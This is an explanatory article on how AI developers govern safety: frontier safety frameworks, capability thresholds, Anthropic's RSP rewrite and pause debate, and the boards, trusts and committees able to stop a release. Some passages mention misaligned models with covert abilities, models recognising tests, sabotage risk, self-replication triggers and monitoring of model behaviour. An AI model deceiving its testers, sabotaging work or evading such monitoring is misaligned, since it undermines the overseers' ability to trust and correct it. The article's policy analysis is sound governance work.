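xAI's 2025 risk management framework planned to give each major risk, such as weapons or loss of control, an "owner" responsible for reducing it. This resembles OpenAI's division of Preparedness by subject, and it raises the same question of who puts the results together. In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 companies that signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, which included making someone responsible for managing safety risks. A commitment of this kind does not reveal how many people do the work at DeepSeek, or whether they can get computing power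 for it.

### Early access and an independent voice

Ethics workers in product companies told researchers that advice given after training leads to patches, which is consistent with Chen's argument for integration. The argument becomes more persuasive as release cycles shorten. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. When Obsolete asked about this, OpenAI referred it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. Testers who have only days with a finished model can find some faults but can hardly ask for a different model. Safety staff who take part in training can act while the model is still easy to change.

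Integrating the two groups does not by itself give anyone more time. Glaese could use her authority over both to start safety tests earlier, or to prevent the tests from delaying a release.

OpenAI's separate teams did not reliably give anyone a complete view of safety work, which weakens the objection that integration leaves nobody with one. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. A single safety lead with access to every result might do better than three teams that seldom share their findings.

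The worry about an independent voice is harder to answer. Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities as the head of a team with its own public mission, and his resignation made news around the world. A safety specialist several levels below a research executive has less standing to object, and outsiders are less likely to notice their departure. Still, Leike could not get his team its computing power, even with his standing. A separate department seems to make disagreement more visible without making the company more likely to act on it.

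A developer could pursue both aims by placing most of its safety engineers with the people who train models and keeping a small separate group that assesses each model's overall risk and reports to someone other than the head of research. That group would need guaranteed access to models and its own computing budget, or it would end up in the same position as Superalignment.

Internal records could show which arrangement works better. If integration works as Chen hopes, safety staff should get working versions of models earlier, and developers should fix more faults during training instead of adding filters afterwards. Records of disagreements would test the objection. After a merger, safety staff might recommend fewer delays because they are solving problems sooner, or because they have stopped raising them. Serious incidents after release should fall only if the problems are being solved.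 It would also help to know how much computing power safety teams requested and received, particularly for research with no benefit to the next product.

OpenAI's history is a poor test because the company changed its leaders, products and pace of release along with its safety teams. Google's move will be a cleaner comparison if the unit keeps most of its 90 staff and the same duties in its new department. Someone with access to the records could compare the periods before and after September 2026, looking at how many days ahead of a Gemini release the unit received the model and how many of its findings led to changes.

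## How a safety framework turns a test result into a decision

Even when a safety team gets a model early and has enough chips to test it properly, executives can still ignore the results. A frontier safety framework is meant to limit that freedom. It is a published policy that states which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what the developer will do if a model has them. Its basic form is an if-then promise, such as that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without filters that block such help.

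METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and explain how the company will update the framework. Nine define capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting release or development.

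### Choosing a threat and a threshold

A developer first chooses which harms to plan for. Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is limited to roughly these three, while Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In February 2026, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons and its references to cyber operations from its policy. It gave no explanation, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to be catastrophic.

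In August 2026, OpenAI's tests of a forthcoming model called Astra triggered the cyber part of the company's safety framework. The same hacking skills would not, on their own, have crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, found it odd "even now" to leave cyber risks out of the core threats.

The developer then has to describe how much help is too much. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. A model reaches Google DeepMind's corresponding level if its help to people with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.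 A tester can count how many steps of a laboratory procedure a novice completes with the model's help, but someone still has to decide how many steps amount to meaningful or significant help.

A threshold also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline matters because each new model usually adds only a little danger to the one before. A company that compared every model with those already on the market might never find one that crossed the threshold, even as the total danger grew.

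### Testing the model and judging the result

Tests can understate what a model is able to do, so testers try to draw out its full ability, for example by having it reason step by step or by taking the best of several answers. They call this elicitation, and only seven of the twelve frameworks cover it.

Anthropic (2026) has acknowledged that some of its tests in the first year of its policy lacked these basic techniques. It also finished one round of testing three days late, and in one domain it did not design its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that none of this had put anyone at much risk. In October 2024 it extended the testing interval from three months to six, and it dropped the specific buffer because nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Both changes have a reasonable technical justification, but they also closed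 a gap between policy and practice by changing the policy, which a developer can always do when it writes its own rules.

Even well-run tests are often inconclusive. In explaining its 2026 policy rewrite, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

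The outcome then depends on how the company treats doubt. Anthropic applied its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025 without being certain that they were necessary. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the higher of its two levels. By September 1, with more evidence, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

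In another uncertain case, Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion. On February 10, 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was then one of its thresholds. It admitted that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for models this capable. But a policy that lets the company decide how to treat unclear evidence also lets it reach either conclusion when the evidence is equally unclear.

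### Safeguards, approval and publication

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards and judge whether they are good enough. OpenAI's test is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) promised stronger requirements for what those words mean in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's comparison of the old and new texts, found that the sections on safeguards did not set any level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Without such a level, two people could disagree about whether a filter that blocks most dangerous requests satisfies the policy.

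Anthropic describes its biological safeguards in more detail. They include classifiers, smaller models that scan what users ask and what the main model answers, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. However, safeguards can fail without the company noticing, even when it has a rule requiring them and the budget and staff to maintain them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's summary on a personal blog. The company raised its earlier rating of the biological and chemical risk as a result.

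Somebody then approves or refuses the next step. At Anthropic this is normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Finally, the company publishes its reasons, usually in a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards that is released with the model. The company decides what to redact.

### When the safeguards fall short

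OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. This matters because an unreleased model can still do damage through the company's own systems. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as points where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. It can therefore continue past a threshold if its safeguards are adequate. METR counted both companies' frameworks among those with conditions for halting both release and development if safeguards are inadequate.

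Meta was blunter. It wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and it could not reduce the risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, makes the narrowest promise to stop. Anthropic commits to delaying development and release in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Neither commitment covers the more ordinary situation, in which several rivals are close behind and some have weak safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in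 other cases, but it does not promise to.

OpenAI may also "adjust" its requirements if another laboratory releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Both policies are based on marginal risk, the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' models already create. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, withholding a similar model prevents little harm.

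This argument is sound for a single model at a given time. But if every developer uses it, each can find that its own contribution is small while the total risk keeps rising. It also brings back the moving comparison that a fixed baseline was meant to exclude. A model may be far more capable than the tools of 2021 and cross the threshold, and the company may still release it because it is only slightly more capable than what a rival sold last month.

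Anthropic has tried to limit its use of arguments about marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on such an argument to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, however small its marginal contribution.

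In May 2026 OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework by August, and that new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Such a rule would apply whether or not a test had shown the model to be dangerous, and OpenAI was still working on the framework for it.

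### The implied promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's policy is the oldest framework, and many other companies modelled theirs on it. The first version, in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to models that could, for instance, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined, expecting to define them as it learned more. Under the policy, it would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

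Anthropic repeated the promise in later versions, including the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which it still called "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, though many readers took the commitment to pause as binding and Anthropic did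 not correct them.

Version 2.0 relaxed other parts of the policy too. The original had made an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own a trigger for stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 made it a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted at the time that Anthropic would only "aim" to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. Anthropic explained that the abilities it had originally described did not need ASL-3 protection. Version 2.0 also replaced fixed tests with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This is stricter in one respect, because the company has to make the case for safety even if no test has found a danger.

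In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that biological misuse was more likely to come from users who got round a model's filters than from an employee who stole the model. That may well be right, but Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month, so it weakened part of the standard just before the standard became binding.

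The policy did change what Anthropic built during these years. The company says ASL-3 led it to develop more accurate classifiers, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the classifiers exist, and other companies have since added similar ones covering biological weapons.

### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the language that implied a pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

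The new policy has two sets of safeguards for each threshold. The first is Anthropic's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and the second is recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. For biological weapons that people already know how to make, Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry recommendation too. The two sets differ for more capable models. The industry recommendation for automated research includes security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Earlier versions of the policy presented that standard as a commitment, but Anthropic's own plan now contains ambitious security research instead.

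Williams and Freund say the new policy changes Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could in theory lead to the same conduct, but only the old one required the company to justify an exception in public before it lowered its protections.

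Anthropic added two kinds of publication to compensate. One, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic grades its progress publicly and tries to avoid weakening a goal just because it has failed to reach it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal set in February 2026 was to become at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, by January 1, 2027. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal met on October 6. This is a better goal than another in the roadmap, launching a research project, because Anthropic had to compare its result with what outsiders had found.

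The other addition is the risk report, in which Anthropic has to assess the overall risk from its released models and some that it uses only internally, and explain whether the benefits justify going ahead. These assessments are due every three to six months. A system card describes one model at the time of its release, and may not explain why the company thought the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists reasons the argument might fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes, so critics can challenge a particular claim.

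METR reviewed the section on automated research in the first report, from February, and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

### The argument over the pause

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that AI safety is a collective action problem, because the danger depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones stop and the others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to study the most advanced models or influence policy. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together, but its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case, and the US government had become more interested in competition and growth. Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites RAND, which judges that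 the highest of its own security levels is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's second argument is about honesty. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold means paying for very expensive safeguards or stopping work, the people who interpret the tests have a reason to find that it hasn't. The policy might then produce reassuring assessments instead of safe models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained the reasoning at length in a blog post. Williams and Freund report that he acknowledged that moving away from the implied pause was the biggest change, and stressed how much work even the ASL-3 protections had taken.

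The collective action argument assumes that competitors would not slow down if Anthropic did, and that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. Any developer that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of the second assumption. Anthropic also concedes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund still accept that the problem is real, but they argue that Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for regulation than it has, since by its own account only common rules would solve it.

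They also think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny, and keeping it would have shown governments that a leading company took the danger seriously. Anthropic is unlikely to get the same reaction if it reports that the risk is high and then justifies a release. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added reporting. Anthropic could also have kept more of the less demanding promises, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level of ability.

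Still, Williams and Freund came to view the rewrite more favourably than they had at first. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. Without the rewrite, they thought, it would probably have left the promise in place and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred an honest description of the company's limits. Mowshowitz was harsher. He wrote in a review of version 3.0 that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. But he too thought it better to abandon a commitment openly than to break it silently later.

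Anthropic's actions give some support to the argument about incentives. Two weeks after Anthropic admitted that it had trouble ruling out the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, version 3.0 of its framework abolished that threshold, along with the duty to produce an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. If the old rule had put pressure on Anthropic's judgement, the pressure would have been greatest at that point. But the same sequence also supports the critics, because the company removed a requirement that was close to applying. Letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold would also have reduced the incentive to deny it. Anthropic describes outside review as an experiment, for which there are no well-established organisations yet.

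### Measuring twice the speed of progress

The threshold for automated AI research was the first major test of the new policy. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Under that version, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubles the speed at which AI itself improves.

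The policy uses numbers to illustrate a doubling in the speed of progress. In a normal year, a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective. The combined gain, or effective scale-up, is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the speed means fitting two normal years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. The total is 81 rather than 18 because yearly gains multiply instead of adding. In general, if normal progress over a given period is a factor of *g*, progress at twice the speed is a factor of *g*² over the same period.

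This requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still grows only threefold, methods have to improve by a factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27 in one year, which is three years' worth of improvement at the usual threefold a year. If computing power instead grew ninefold, a ninefold improvement in methods would be enough, but much of the acceleration would then come from buying chips. The policy therefore also requires that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend seems likely to produce still faster progress.

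The normal speed is also a matter of judgement. Anthropic compares current progress both with the speed it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose progress had been a factor of 9 a year and would have slowed to 3 without AI, but AI tools kept it at 9. AI would have doubled the speed, since two years of progress at the slower rate (3 × 3) would take one. But progress would be no faster than before, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and made this point explicit in July. It argued that such a trend might continue at the same speed, whereas the threshold is meant to catch AI progress that feeds on itself. It also admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

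Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's example, this would be a 76-fold gain instead of the 81-fold gain at a factor of two, a difference probably too small to measure reliably. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

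Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, disagreed with it based on the public evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded on November 6 that Anthropic did seem to have crossed the threshold. METR had just found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier (AP, 2026). That figure does not establish whether Anthropic crossed the threshold, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest progress made without AI's help, and last year's progress may not qualify.

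On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its planned share sale. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Allowing forecasts makes sense because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research that produced it is already over. But outsiders cannot check a forecast that the company keeps confidential, and Zinner notes that the filing did not identify the models or give a date.

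The declaration fits the argument that companies will be more candid when candour has milder consequences. It also shows how little such a declaration now triggers automatically. Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive records of its critical AI development work, have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models, and test its models' alignment more systematically. Its promises to delay also become relevant, but only if it has the required evidence about its competitors. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". It remained free to stop for other reasons, and on November 30 it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

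## Who can stop a release

Every safety framework leaves the release decision to someone, usually the chief executive or a small group of executives. The committees, councils and trusts around them vary widely in how much authority they have over that decision, which is hard to judge from their names.

### A ladder of decision rights

The weakest right a body can have is to be consulted. Executives must ask for its opinion but can ignore it. A body with a right to a written answer can make executives give reasons for rejecting its advice, which leaves a record that a board or a court might read later. A right of approval means a release must wait until the body agrees, while a veto lets the body block a release that would otherwise go ahead. The strongest right is to remove the people who decide.

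If a company needs a committee's approval to release a model, it can't release the model until the committee acts, whereas a committee that only has a veto must act to stop the release. A veto is therefore of little use to people who hear about a release too late.

The power to remove a company's leaders does not necessarily include lesser powers over its decisions. Shareholders who can dismiss directors, for example, usually cannot order them to delay a product. A body whose only power is removal must be willing to replace the company's leadership to stop a single release, and it may reasonably decide that most releases do not justify that.

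### Anthropic's officer and board

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer has six duties. The officer approves decisions about training and release, checks major contracts against the policy, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also receives reports of possible breaches, interprets the policy in doubtful cases, and proposes changes to it.

This is a right of approval, but the officer shares it with the chief executive. Together they make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company should do next. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. As a co-founder, Kaplan is harder to overrule than a compliance manager, but he also helped lead the research that the officer has to judge.

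Anthropic's board normally receives a risk report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The report also goes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses most of the directors. If a report relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk, the board and the Trust must both approve it. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether a report relies that heavily on the argument. Anthropic can also release models between reports.

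Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who makes sure that Anthropic gets these approvals before it proceeds. In October 2026, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The committee helps oversee model safety, which is a much vaguer power than a veto. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that he had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus for the company to defer to the board on releases.

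### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Trust because ordinary company law makes directors answerable only to shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could already legally weigh the public interest against profit, but nobody could remove them for failing to do so. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic) describes a special class of stock that lets five trustees with no financial interest in the company elect and remove some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the Trust's share of the board was planned to grow over time from one director in five to three in five. The Trust now chooses four of the seven directors.

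The Trust's power is therefore mainly at the top of the company, and it has only scattered rights over decisions below that level. Its founding description entitles it to notice of certain major company actions, and Anthropic did not expect it to intervene in day-to-day decisions. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), went further and described the Trust as able to block important decisions. For model releases, the clearest basis for that description is the Trust's role in approving risk reports that rely on marginal risk.

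Anthropic expanded the Trust's powers on April 29, 2026, letting it request an outside review of any risk report and approve the reviewers. The company also promised it regular briefings. The trustees cannot use these powers to stop a release, but they can get a second opinion from people whom management did not choose alone. The powers are in the safety policy, which the board can change after consulting the Trust, without its consent. The trustees would have to rely on the directors they had elected to protect these powers.

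Those directors may not have a majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that one of the Trust's four seats was empty in early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie. The shareholders' directors could therefore have outvoted the Trust's directors on a release.

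Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 added another centre of power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that this share disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust's relative power should grow as founders leave.

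A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, under "failsafe" provisions in its founding description. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to these provisions before outsiders could read the trust agreement. After Anthropic filed the agreement, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust is much better able to resist outside investors who want faster releases than founders who have the staff's support.

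Few people can sue to enforce the trust agreement. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can, but, as Sharma explains, other shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year beforehand and throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected for Anthropic, a stake that size would probably cost tens of billions of dollars or more.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

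OpenAI separates the levels of authority more clearly. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can then intervene. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it was to oversee. Altman left the committee that September, and OpenAI said it could delay a release until the company addressed safety concerns.

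In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to be satisfied that the change was consistent with the nonprofit's charitable purpose, and they used this leverage to impose conditions. The memorandum with California makes the Safety and Security Committee part of the Foundation and authorises it to halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker describes. Because OpenAI writes those thresholds, executives could otherwise answer the committee's objection by pointing out that the model had passed.

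Delaware's conditions also require the business's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but may only observe meetings of the commercial board. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano on similar terms. He is an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust.

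The committee has a veto, and the Foundation above it can appoint and remove every director of the business. This gives them more formal power than Anthropic's Trust, which cannot directly stop an ordinary release. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the business's board, so they might have to remove themselves if they wanted to remove that board for releasing a dangerous model.

### Review councils at Google DeepMind and Microsoft

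Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its Responsibility and Safety Council and AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan for responding to a model that reaches a warning threshold. General release has to wait until the appropriate body finds the safety case adequate. This right of approval is a stronger power than any Google's 2019 advisory council had. But the framework lets Google choose which body is appropriate, and the council members work for the company.

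At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on a highly capable model. A Responsible AI Council of senior leaders settles larger questions. This arrangement probably produces quick decisions that product teams obey. Nobody outside management has to agree, although Microsoft's board oversees the programme as it does the rest of the business.

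### Three lines of defence

A board can use its powers well only if it knows what is happening several levels below it. Banks and other large companies often use three lines of defence to keep the board informed. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett applied this model to AI developers. The first line is the teams that build and run the product, who are responsible for managing its risks. The second is a risk or compliance function that sets standards for those teams and challenges their judgements. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are working and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines.

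Suppose a research team tests whether a model can help with biological weapons and finds that it offers little help. A risk specialist in the second line might ask whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. An auditor would check whether the specialist reviewed every model that the rules cover, what happened to the specialist's objections, and whether the summary for the board left any of them out, but would not usually repeat the test.

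All frontier developers have a first line, and most have at least part of a second. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group do second-line work, though Anthropic's officer also approves releases, which makes it harder for the officer to challenge them independently. The third line, internal audit, is weakest at the younger companies. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argued that frontier developers lacked this function and that their boards therefore depended on management's account of the risks. Microsoft and Google's parent company have internal auditors, as large listed companies generally do, but an auditor trained in finance may struggle to judge a safety test.

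Anthropic has since adopted some substitutes. It regularly reviews how it implements the policy and commissions an outside compliance review about once a year. The outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they made anyone safer, so it could catch policy-practice decoupling but would miss means-ends decoupling. Schuett did not consider internal audit a complete answer either, because executives can understaff it or influence what it examines. There is also limited evidence that the three lines model reduces harm, even in industries that have used it for years.

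### What happened when boards used their power

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote on the dismissal. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Employees were waiting for a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

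The law firm that later reviewed the episode attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The episode therefore tested the board's power to remove a chief executive, and is weaker evidence about whether a board could delay a particular model. Employees might have accepted a delay, which would have affected them much less than losing their leader. Still, the directors held the strongest formal right and could not make the dismissal last a week, because the staff and the main investor could take the company's value elsewhere.

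The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, was in a much weaker position because it could only advise. An ethics board is a group, often of outside experts, that judges a company's projects against ethical principles. In 2019 Axon's board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced it would develop such drones to stop school shootings.

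Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned, and Rick Smith, the company's chief executive, paused the drone project within days of announcing it. Axon then set up a new advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The members who resigned probably had more influence over the drone by leaving than by voting, because their resignations made the news, but they could resign only once. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, a use that the original board had advised against six years earlier.

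Companies can also bypass an approval requirement without abolishing it. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for that approval. Microsoft at first disputed this and later confirmed it.

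### Why a veto may go unused

In each of these cases somebody objected, but a body with a veto may never try to use it. Often it knows only what management reports. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. OpenAI's current committee should be better informed because its chair can attend the commercial board's meetings, but he will still miss anything that management doesn't bring to the board. At Anthropic, employees draft the risk report and the chief executive approves it before the Trust receives it. The Trust also receives the internal feedback, which should make a serious disagreement among the staff harder to hide.

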